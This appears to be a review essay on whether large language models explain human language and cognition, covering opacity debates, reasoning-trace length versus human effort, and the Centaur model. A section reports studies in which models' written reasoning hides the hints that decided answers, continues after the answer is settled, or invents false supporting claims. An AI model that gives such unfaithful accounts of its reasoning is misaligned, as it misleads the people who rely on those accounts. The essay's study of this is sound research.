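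In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reject both claims. Companies keep many details of their LLMs secret, but Kodner and colleagues argue that even a fully public LLM would not be a theory, because nobody understands how it works and "prediction is not explanation". They compare LLMs with a linguistic theory of subject-verb agreement. English speakers accept "I say she walks" but most reject "I say she walk". According to the theory, the verb copies the person and number of its subject, and the structure of the sentence determines which noun it copies from. The theory therefore predicts that no language makes verbs agree with whichever noun comes third. An LLM may give the correct English sentence a higher probability, but nobody can tell from its parameters which kinds of agreement human languages never use.

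Piantadosi drew a comparison with physics, where a network could help decide whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. Kodner and colleagues answer that the physicist starts with two clearly stated hypotheses, and the network only helps choose between them. For language, Piantadosi presents the network itself as the hypothesis. Their objection succeeds against the claim that an LLM is already a theory, because a theory has to contain claims that people can reason from, and nobody can yet state what an LLM's theory of grammatical agreement is.

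Piantadosi's argument against Chomsky is harder to dismiss, because it needs only a how-possibly explanation. He applies Ong's point that an LLM's success can show that text is sufficient, and adds that nobody built a grammar into the network. Kodner and colleagues reply that networks are not blank slates. In one experiment, researchers trained several types of network on a small data set that fitted two rules, one based on the order of items and the other on their hierarchical structure. Some types learned the first rule and others the second, so their designs favoured one or the other without anybody intending it. An LLM's success shows that some learner could manage the task, but if nobody knows what its design contributes, it is unclear how much we can infer from this about innate knowledge.

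It can also be unclear what the network has learned. GPT-2 got a perfect score on a set of test sentences that checks whether LLMs choose correctly between words such as "himself" and "herself", which must refer to the right noun in the sentence. But Kodner and colleagues noticed that every sentence began with the relevant noun, sometimes preceded by a word such as "the", and ended with the pronoun. A program that always matched the pronoun to the first noun would also have scored 100%. They therefore disagree with researchers who find an LLM's successes more informative than its failures, because a success may come from a shortcut like this, while a failure at least rules out that particular model with that training.

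Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) similarly conclude in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* that LLMs "hardly offer any explanations for language". Some of their evidence is badly out of date. They report that ChatGPT took a sentence about a child eating breakfast with dirty socks to mean that the socks were part of the meal, but an early chatbot's mistake is weak evidence about later ones. Their more lasting contribution is a test. An LLM would become more relevant to linguistics if it predicted that people find one type of sentence harder to process than another, no existing theory gave a reason to expect this, and experiments then confirmed it. They knew of no such result in 2023.

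An opaque LLM could pass this test, because the test requires new predictions and evidence from people but no knowledge of the LLM's internals. Passing would reduce link uncertainty in the way Sullivan recommends. But linguists would still want to know why the sentence is hard, which the LLM could not explain.

### Prediction without mechanism

In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt think that critics expect too much of models. Many good scientific models do not describe mechanisms. Newton's theory of gravity predicts the orbits of planets accurately, but does not explain how gravity travels through space. Thermometers gave reliable measurements long before physicists agreed on what temperature was.

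They argue that a model can capture modal structure without a mechanism. Modal structure is the pattern of what can happen, what cannot and what is likely, including in cases nobody has observed. An LLM assigns probabilities to sentences no one has written. If those probabilities reliably match what speakers would say and accept, the LLM has captured something about the language beyond its training text. In one early experiment, researchers trained a small network to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time overall, and 82% of the time when as many as four misleading nouns stood between the subject and the verb. This is impressive, though the researchers had trained the network for that one task.

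Ladyman and Nefdt consider LLMs good models of their training text, decent models of how language could be learned under special conditions, and possibly models of language itself. They do not claim that LLMs reveal the rules in people's heads, and they give opacity as one reason.

Both sides appeal to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and predicted the positions of the planets by combining circular motions. Kodner and colleagues treat this as a warning, because astronomers who were satisfied with accurate predictions might never have put the Sun at the centre. Ladyman and Nefdt draw almost the opposite lesson, that Ptolemy's model captured real regularities even though its arrangement was wrong. They place LLMs somewhere between Ptolemy's model and that of Kepler, who described the planets' orbits correctly but not the forces behind them. Since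 both sides agree about what LLMs do, their dispute is mainly about how much credit a model deserves for description.

Kepler's laws are easier to reason from than an LLM, so the comparison between them is too generous to LLMs in that respect. The three laws can be stated in a few sentences, and Newton could reason from them towards a theory of gravity. An LLM such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 may contain regularities of comparable importance, but a linguist has to extract them before anyone can use them in an argument.

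Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, takes a position between these two. He thinks the case for LLMs as explanatory models is strongest where researchers study how language is learned and control the training themselves. For example, English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with singular nouns. Researchers trained small language models on 100 million words after removing every example of this construction. The models still generalised to new examples of it, probably by drawing on related constructions that are more common. This is a how-possibly explanation of how a person might learn a rare phrase. Because the researchers controlled the training data, they know that the learning did not depend on seeing the construction, and nobody could establish this for a commercial chatbot. Millière also thinks that studying models' internals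 can strengthen such explanations, and he considers it premature to claim that LLMs have refuted Chomsky.

Radoslaw Cichy and Daniel Kaiser are more optimistic. In a 2019 article about deep neural networks in general, they argued that networks can provide explanations that refer to purpose. For example, a network trained to recognise objects might detect edges because edges help it do so, and the same might be true of human vision. They also value networks for exploration. A network is known to share some properties with the mind and to lack others, and researchers can investigate the rest. Ladyman and Nefdt accept the general case for treating networks as scientific models but question the claims about purpose and the optimism about opacity.

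Explanations by purpose avoid much of the problem of opacity, because engineers know the training objective, but they are harder to apply to LLMs than to vision. Recognising objects is plainly one purpose of human vision, but predicting the next token may not be what human language is for. Companies also fine-tune LLMs to be useful products, which has little to do with how children learn to speak.

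### Aren't brains opaque too?

Defenders of LLMs sometimes argue that if opacity disqualified LLMs, it should also disqualify brains, which neuroscientists study even though nobody fully understands them. Kodner and colleagues themselves describe both human cognition and large LLMs as black boxes.

Researchers can learn about both brains and LLMs by giving them tasks and interfering with their parts. This is much easier with an open-weight LLM, which is a good argument for studying LLMs. Ladyman and Nefdt note that linguists who study aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, have to wait for injuries to happen. In an LLM, researchers can deliberately disable a component, observe the effect on the model's language, then restore the component and try another.

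The brain's opacity does little to justify using an opaque LLM to explain people. Neuroscientists want to explain the brain, so its opacity is the reason for their research. A psychologist who offers an LLM as the explanation cannot justify the LLM's opacity in this way.

Suppose Anna keeps choosing slot machine A, and a psychologist wants to know why. Anna has an identical twin who grew up with her and makes the same choices in every test. The twin is an excellent model of Anna, with far less link uncertainty than any LLM. But the twin's choices do not explain Anna's, because they need explaining in the same way. So even a very strong link between model and target is not enough when the question is what procedure produces the choices and nobody knows the procedure in either case.

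The twin could still be useful. If Anna were unavailable, the psychologist could run experiments on her sister, discover that she abandons a machine after two losses in a row, and propose that Anna follows the same rule. The rule would explain Anna's behavior, and the twin would have helped the psychologist find it. In her later work, Sullivan similarly says that a model induces an explanation instead of being one. Biologists use fruit flies in this way too, but they have a general reason to expect some findings about flies to apply to people, since the two species share ancestors and many genes. Anna and her twin share even more. People and LLMs share a great deal of text, but how much else they share is an open question that researchers have to investigate for each finding.

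### Which questions does opacity block?

Whether opacity matters therefore depends on what a researcher wants to know about people.

| Question | Example | Does the model's opacity block an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What will people do? | Which slot machine will the next volunteer choose? | No, if researchers have tested the model on similar people and tasks |
| What should a theory account for? | Which types of sentence are unexpectedly hard to read? | No, because researchers can check each prediction with readers |
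| Could a learner acquire this ability from this evidence? | Could someone learn to say "a beautiful five days" without hearing such phrases? | Partly, because unknown features of the model's design may have helped it |
| What procedure do people use? | Do volunteers keep a running value for each machine, or count wins? | Yes, until researchers find the model's procedure and evidence that people share it |
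| What would happen if part of the procedure changed? | What would a volunteer choose if they revised their expectations more slowly? | Yes, unless researchers can identify and change the corresponding part of the model |

Even the last two questions do not require a completely transparent LLM. Researchers might find a pattern of activations that tracks the value of each slot machine, show that changing it changes the LLM's choices, and then look for signs of the same process in volunteers. They could do this without understanding the rest of the LLM.

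## Do a model's answers and written reasoning show how it works?

The easiest way to look for a model's procedure is to study its output. Researchers can compare its answers with people's. Many recent LLMs also write pages of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning looks like a record of how they reach their answers.

### Two clocks

Kodner and colleagues borrow an example from a 2023 paper by the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. Two clocks look identical from the outside, but clock A is digital and clock B is analogue. Someone who has opened only clock A might wrongly conclude that clock B is digital too. The clocks are a case of multiple realisability, which causes the most trouble when the systems are black boxes.

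Guest and Martin argue that researchers often mistakenly infer that a network works like people because it behaves like people. A network that works as people do should behave as they do, but the reverse does not follow. Similarly, a wet street does not prove that it rained, because a street cleaner could have wet it. A failure to behave like people is stronger evidence that the network works differently, just as a dry street shows that it hasn't rained. But a model may also fail because it misread the instructions, so a failure counts only if the test is fair.

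Researchers who use networks have not always made this mistake. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, compare connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units, before and after about 2010. Researchers in the older tradition built networks to explore what their theories implied. James McClelland, one of its leading figures, warned in 2009 that a good fit to the data never shows that a model is the true explanation. Some researchers in the newer tradition treat prediction as the goal and say that understanding a phenomenon means above all being able to predict it.

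*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) rejects some philosophers' argument that multiple realisability lets psychologists ignore the machinery, because the same thought could run on neurons or silicon. The rejection seems right, since the more mechanisms could produce a behaviour, the more a psychologist needs evidence about which one does.

### How much is a match worth?

The value of a match depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that an LLM uses the same mechanism as people and that it uses a different one. The LLM then gives the same answers as people on some test. If a model with the same mechanism would match with probability 0.9, and a model with a different mechanism would match with probability 0.8, then

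odds of the same mechanism = 1 × 0.9/0.8 = 1.125

This is a probability of 1.125/2.125, or 53%. The researcher started at 50% and has learned almost nothing.

A diagnostic test is one that models with a different mechanism from people's would probably fail. If such models would match people with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, the odds that a matching model shares the human mechanism are 0.9/0.1 = 9, a probability of 90%.

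Ten independent matches on the weak test would raise the probability that the mechanism is the same from 50% to only 76%, and it would take nineteen to equal one diagnostic match. Tests of the same model on similar problems are rarely independent, so in practice even nineteen would not be enough. A failure on the weak test would shift the probability more than a success. A failure has probability 0.1 if the mechanism is the same and 0.2 if it is different, so it would lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

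The conclusion also depends on how likely the researcher thought a shared mechanism was beforehand. A researcher who started at only 10% would end at 11% after the weak match and at 50% after the diagnostic one. Yax and Palminteri recommend a Bayesian framework for inferring how LLMs work from their behaviour, and say that these initial expectations should reflect the model's "umwelt", the way it perceives and interacts with the world. An LLM receives tokens instead of sights and sounds, which is a reason to start well below 50%.

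### Raven's matrices in digits

Shah and colleagues divide a comparison between models and people into four stages. Researchers adapt a human task for the model, state a linking hypothesis, measure how well the model matches people, and compare several models or altered versions of one. Their running example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people see a grid of shapes with one missing and choose the shape that completes it.

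To adapt the test, Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with symbols for properties such as type, size and colour. A much simpler puzzle of the same kind would be:

1 2 3

2 3 4

3 4 ?

The answer is 5. The conversion keeps the relations between the items but removes the need to identify which properties of a shape matter. A person who finds the original test hard may be struggling with this step.

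The linking hypothesis then determines what counts as a response. Researchers might ask the LLM to choose among the candidate answers, as people do, or examine its activations for signs that it represents the relations between the rows. An LLM could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

When researchers measure the match, Shah and colleagues want them to look beyond the total score, at whether errors and response times change in the same way as the problems get harder. Items that separate rival explanations deserve particular attention. In the puzzle above, a model that simply adds one to the previous number also gets 5. A better item would be:

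1 2 4

2 3 5

3 4 ?

Adding one still gives 5, but the pattern in the other rows requires 6.

Webb and colleagues showed that LLMs could solve digit matrices about as well as people. Shah and colleagues regard a match between a single model and people as, at most, proof that such a match is possible. Later researchers varied the models, problem formats and prompts to see what affected success. It also helps to compare the LLM with a simple program that uses only information about which symbols tend to follow which. If the program does as well as the LLM, the task was not testing reasoning. These comparisons are the most useful stage of the research for studying mechanism, because changing a model's training or input is an experiment even if nobody examines the model's internals.

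### Four linking hypotheses

The four linking hypotheses that Shah and colleagues discuss would lead to different measurements on the matrix task.

| Linking hypothesis | What researchers would measure | What they would assume |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Whether the model's activations reflect the relations in the matrix | Distances or directions among activations correspond to how people represent the items |
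| Surprisal | Whether the correct answer is more probable than the others | What the model finds improbable, people find hard to process |
| Prompting | Which answer the model gives when asked | The model's reply draws on the ability that the task tests in people |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model writes more before answering harder problems | More text corresponds to more mental work |

Similarity between a model's activations can explain, for example, why people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, if the activations for "robin" are closer to those for "bird" than the activations for "penguin" are. But the result can change with the layer researchers choose and the way they measure distance. Researchers can avoid these choices by asking models and people to rate how similar pairs of things are, then comparing the patterns of ratings. *A flexible behavioral method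 for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* did this and found that the ratings of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were very similar in structure to people's. The models matched people in general but had trouble reproducing the differences between individuals.

The choice of layer creates a similar problem for surprisal. Researchers normally calculate surprisal from the model's final output, but Shah and colleagues cite evidence that estimates from intermediate layers sometimes fit human reading better. A psychologist who tries every layer and reports the best fit has had more chances to find a match.

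Prompting allows the most direct comparison between a model and people, since both answer the same question. But small changes in wording can alter an LLM's answers, and some models tend to answer yes regardless of the question. Such a model will appear to agree with people whenever most of the correct answers are yes.

### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

Reasoning traces are the newest of these links. In 2022 researchers found that LLMs did better on simple logic and maths problems if they first wrote out intermediate steps, which became known as a chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI's o1 became the first in a line of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to write out the steps automatically, and much of this training rewards the model for correct answers.

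Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared these traces with human thinking in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the tokens in each model's trace, because timing the models would mostly have measured the hardware, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*.

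*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the results for DeepSeek-R1. Within each kind of problem, the correlation between trace length and people's response times averaged 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across the kinds of problem, it was 0.97. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on only a few averages, and almost any measure of difficulty would rank arithmetic below ARC. The correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times, which is a lot for a model that wasn't designed to imitate people.

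Some of the match might come from question length, since long questions take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems that involve choosing between possible explanations. Question length correlated with people's response times at 0.67, but the traces of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B still predicted those times after the researchers controlled for question length.

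In one of three critical letters about De Varda and colleagues' paper, Yueqing Hu argued that reasoning traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps a model produce its next tokens without describing the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can predict how much thinking a problem takes people even if the trace doesn't accurately describe the model's computation. They added that people's accounts of their own thinking aren't a transparent record of it either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

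The reply defends a modest claim well. A student who fills more scrap paper probably found the problem harder, whatever is written on the paper. But a psychologist who wants to know how the student solved it has to read the paper, so it matters whether the paper records the real method.

Marin Dujmović raised the issue of mechanism more directly by comparing a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel further, but nobody would infer from this that they move in the same way. De Varda and colleagues accepted that their finding does not show a shared algorithm. They placed it at the rational level, which concerns how a system should spend effort given the problems it faces. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a related pattern in content moderation decisions. It likewise notes that systems with different internals can allocate effort similarly if both adapt to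 the structure of the task.

### What happens when researchers change the traces?

In the remaining letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace completely. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding double-digit numbers, although people took longer on the double-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suspect that reasoning models have seen hard problems paired with long worked solutions during training, and are reproducing that pattern.

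Hu and Wang ran a larger test. They gave six tasks to GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Trace length correlated with human response time on every task at every setting, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. They then compared types of arithmetic problem that people find easier or harder, such as adding two numbers or three. The models wrote more for the harder type in 47 of 48 comparisons.

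One detail of their results is hard to explain as general wordiness. When problems are presented in digits, people are slower at sums that involve carrying, such as 17 + 25, than at sums that don't. When the problems are in words, the difference is too small to be reliable. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, and the smaller model matched it less closely.

These results weaken the claim that traces do not reflect difficulty. Vankov and colleagues compared single- and double-digit sums using 12 problems, whereas Hu and Wang used 168 arithmetic problems. But Hu and Wang go too far when they argue that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence because it persists across effort settings. Changing the setting hardly affected the length of the traces, especially in arithmetic, so it was a weak test of the match. Removing the trace is a stronger intervention, and it suggests that on most of these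 tasks GPT-OSS-120B could get the answer without writing anything first.

Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment that gives better evidence against the idea that the models are only copying the lengths of worked solutions. It compared large models with small ones trained to imitate their traces, a process called distillation. The large models' traces had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, and the small models' traces only 0.34. The small models still wrote long traces, so they should have kept more of the match if copying long solutions were enough to produce it. The match therefore seems to depend partly on the reinforcement learning that rewarded the large models for correct answers. The researchers could infer this without examining the inside of any model.

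The length of a model's reasoning trace can match human effort overall even when longer attempts relate differently to success in models and people. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) tested reasoning models on problems from the ARC family and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between trace length and human response times. But the relation between the length of an attempt and its chance of success ran in opposite directions for people and for the five models the researchers could test, apparently because people tend to give up on problems where the models carry on. This second comparison is diagnostic in the sense of the earlier calculation because it distinguishes people from models even though both spend more effort on harder problems.

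### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A reasoning trace would be much more valuable to psychologists if it described the steps that led to the answer. Researchers test whether it does by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind and reports that reasoning models mention the hints that changed their answers only a minority of the time.

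Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A model's computation is spread over many activations, so any prose summary will omit something. In some models, more than half of the traces that had been counted as unfaithful were faithful by other tests. They also found that models mention hints much more often when allowed to write more. The distinction between an incomplete trace and an unfaithful one is fair, but leaving out the hint that decided the answer is a serious omission if the trace is supposed to explain that answer.

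Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs of the answer in a model's activations before it began to reason. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of yes-or-no questions. In one set, the models had to judge whether a sentence about a footballer was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon. Using 500 examples from each set, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then checked whether new examples lay towards the "yes" or the "no" end of that direction.

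The method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing would score 0.5. On questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, the score was at least 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

That difference between tasks makes sense, because written reasoning raised the largest Gemma model's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90% but barely improved it on anachronisms. When a model can reach an answer without written reasoning, much of what it writes comes after the answer is settled, so the answer is easier to predict beforehand than when the model has to work it out in writing.

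Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along the direction they had found, which often reversed the answer. Some models then generated false claims that supported the new answer, including one that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model gave correct reasons and then a conclusion that did not follow from them. Either kind of written reasoning would mislead a psychologist who took it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

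The experiment has limits. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that a signal predicting the answer may reflect a general impression, such as implausibility, instead of a settled decision. The written reasoning could also still affect the answer. When they replaced the models' reasoning on anachronisms with a misleading argument, every model changed its answer more than half the time. These were older models without special training in reasoning. In the one reasoning model they tried, they could sometimes predict the answer but had little success in changing it.

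Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* covers much larger reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters. The researchers compared what the model wrote at each stage of its reasoning trace with the answer indicated by its activations. On easier tasks, the model often kept writing as if it were deliberating after its answer was already readable from its activations. But when it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course, its activations usually showed real uncertainty. A trace can therefore be more informative at some points than at others, and a reader cannot easily identify those points from the text alone.

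Researchers can also test a reasoning trace by its effects. If written reasoning works like careful thought in people, more of it should reduce the errors that people make when they answer too quickly. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that larger reasoning budgets did not bring the predicted reduction in bias. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that more reasoning did make the strongest models less susceptible to nudges, such as a preselected option. The effect of extra reasoning therefore depends on the model and the bias, and a longer trace does not necessarily mean more careful thought.

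### What can researchers learn without opening the model?

Behavioural experiments can still show which problems an LLM gets wrong, whether its errors resemble people's, and which changes to its input or training affect those errors. Yax and Palminteri point out that psychologists developed these methods to study minds without direct access to the brain. The experiments can also rule out a proposed procedure. If a model answers 6 in the second number puzzle and follows the same pattern on many new puzzles of that kind, it is not just adding one to the previous number.

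But the answer does not show whether the model found the pattern along the rows or down the columns, since both give 6. Researchers could write puzzles for which these two methods give different answers, but they could then think of other methods that those puzzles don't distinguish. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, but they know roughly how many digits a person can hold in mind and how long simple mental steps take, so they can rule out any procedure that would need too much memory or time. An LLM can have every number in the puzzle available at once, which leaves many more procedures possible.

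## What did Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, show?

Centaur is an LLM that researchers fine-tuned to predict what people do in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025) presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Centaur predicted people's choices better than nearly all the specialised models in the comparison. Critics have since tested the same downloadable model and found behaviour that no person would produce.

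### Building Centaur

Binz and colleagues first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote every experiment by hand as text. Each document contains the instructions given to one participant, followed by every stimulus, choice and outcome in order. For a slot machine session, for instance, the text might record that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got nothing. In other experiments, participants remembered letters, predicted the weather from cards, or picked the odd one out of three objects.

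They also needed an LLM they could modify. According to The New York Times (2025), Binz could do little with the closed models available before Meta released the first Llama in 2023. Centaur uses a later version, Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters.

Binz and colleagues left all 70 billion unchanged and added a small set of new ones, called adapters. Much of the work in an LLM consists of multiplying a list of activations, X, by a large matrix of parameters, W. An adapter adds a correction to the result:

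output = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training adjusts only L₁ and L₂, which together contain far fewer numbers than W, while α scales the correction. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. L₁ then has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, so together they contain about 131,000. Across the whole model, the adapters amount to 0.15% of Llama's parameters, or roughly 105 million numbers. Training them took about five days on a single graphics processor. The training objective measured only how much probability the model gave to the participants' choices, not how well it predicted the rest of the text.

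Any difference between Centaur and the original Llama therefore comes from Psych-101. Three other versions of Llama, fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning, predicted people's behavior no better than the original.

### Predicting new people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Their main measure, the negative log-likelihood, is the average surprisal of people's choices, calculated with natural logarithms instead of in bits. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options gives 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the score a model would get if it always gave the participant's choice a probability of 64%. Llama scored 0.58 (equivalent to 56%) and the specialised cognitive models 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

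The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could adapt to each participant's habits by reading what they had done so far.

In an additional analysis of two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each response without seeing the participant's other responses. It then did only about as well as the specialised models, which suggests that its lead in these experiments came largely from using each participant's other responses. That ability is useful for forecasting, but it is not evidence that Centaur has a better account of how people weigh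 up gambles.

Centaur also had to predict behaviour in experiments that Psych-101 did not contain. One was a new version of the two-step task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the usual version, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly. Some players are model-free, which means that they learn by habit and choose again whichever spaceship led to treasure. Others are model-based, which means that they use a mental map of where the spaceships go. If a spaceship makes a rare flight and the player finds treasure, a model-free player would take the same spaceship again, but a model-based player would take the other one, because it usually flies to the planet where the treasure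 was. Most people seem to combine the two approaches.

Another test added a third slot machine to a task that usually has two. Psych-101 includes tasks with two machines and tasks with more than three, but none with three. A third test used logic problems from law school entrance exams.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
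| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The specialised model consists of equations that psychologists can read, with parameters fitted to the two-machine task. With three slot machines, it did barely better than random guessing, which would have scored 1.10. Centaur also did better than Llama on six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though in one of them the difference was too small to be reliable.

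### Behaving like a participant

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Binz and colleagues therefore ran Centaur on its own in three experiments, adding its own choices to the text instead of a participant's. In the horizon task, which uses two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players relied on habit, some on knowledge of the task's structure and some on both, as people do.

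In the remaining experiment, participants predicted another player's moves in economic games. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent whose choices had matching statistics. Taking the participant's role, Centaur correctly predicted the human players' moves 64% of the time and the artificial agents' moves 35% of the time. People in the original study had also found the human players easier to predict. The result suggests that Centaur has learned something specific to how people play such games. It does not show that Centaur thinks about other players' motives, because a model that had only learned which moves people typically make could also predict human players better than artificial ones.

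### The brain-imaging result

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's activations with existing functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) brain scans from 94 people, who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. These scans track changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity.

The researchers recorded Centaur's activations before each choice and after each outcome, and condensed them into a smaller set of numbers that kept 95% of the variation. For each person and brain region, they used two blocks of scans to fit a formula that predicts brain activity from those numbers, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's in every layer they examined, and both did better than the quantities in a standard cognitive model. Centaur's correlation with brain activity peaked at about 0.37.

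The predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. Participants pressed buttons with that hand, so Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain the result, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues extend this doubt to the whole analysis. They suspect that Centaur and the brain both reflect the demands of the task, in which case the accurate predictions would not show whether the two meet those demands in the same way.

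A second analysis used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences, mainly to check that training on psychology experiments had not weakened Llama's existing match with brain activity during reading. The result supports this. Fine-tuning improved the correlation with brain activity by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), although the improvement was not statistically significant in any single layer.

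### Remembering 256 digits

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues argue that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur hard enough, and report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady's news story in *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), describes two examples. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. In a test of reaction time, it could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond.

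The memory result follows from how attention works in LLMs. It gives the model access to every digit in the list, so repeating a long list is little more than copying. Psych-101 includes a digit-memory experiment, but training on it evidently did not give Centaur a general limit on memory.

The 1-millisecond response is a different kind of error. Some Psych-101 documents include response times in the text, stating for example that a participant pressed X in 381 milliseconds. Centaur generates these numbers as it does any other text, so they don't measure how fast it runs. A person could not react in 1 millisecond, because signals take much longer than that to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the hand. Centaur has no eye or hand to cause such delays, and its training did not reliably teach it to generate response times that allow for them.

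Psychologists rarely ask volunteers to remember 256 digits, so Centaur might still be useful for ordinary experiments. But Binz and colleagues claimed that it can simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language", which includes experiments with 256 digits. Bowers and colleagues add that even if Centaur passed these tests, it would not give psychologists a theory, because predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it.

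### Predicting choices without being able to generate them

Namazova and colleagues set aside the question of whether Centaur explains human cognition. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and biologists find it extremely useful. Centaur could similarly serve as a simulated participant for trying out experiments, however opaque it is, provided that it behaves like a person when it makes choices on its own.

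Good predictions do not guarantee that a model will behave like a person when it plays by itself. Suppose a volunteer plays slot machine A 52 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays B for the remaining 48 trials. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the model plays by itself and starts with A, it will play A on every trial, so it will never reproduce the volunteer's switch to B when A stopped paying.

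Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task of this kind. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials they swapped the odds. Centaur predicted the choices in their test data better than Llama did, but it adapted less when it played by itself. In some runs it stayed with the original machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own play looked more like normal learning. Although the test data came from a simple learning model with known parameters rather than from volunteers, people and animals are known to switch within several trials of such a change, so the runs that never switched are clearly failures.

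In the horizon task, participants play two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and participants then make either one or six free choices. People with six choices left are more willing to try the less familiar machine, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but it did not show this effect when it played the task itself. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task. They compared total winnings and a single estimate of how much players valued information, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine as the game went on. The second comparison is more demanding, because two sets of players can win similar amounts while exploring at different times.

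The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and must notice when the rule changes. A specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did and also behaved more like them. Centaur more often kept using an old rule or abandoned a correct one.

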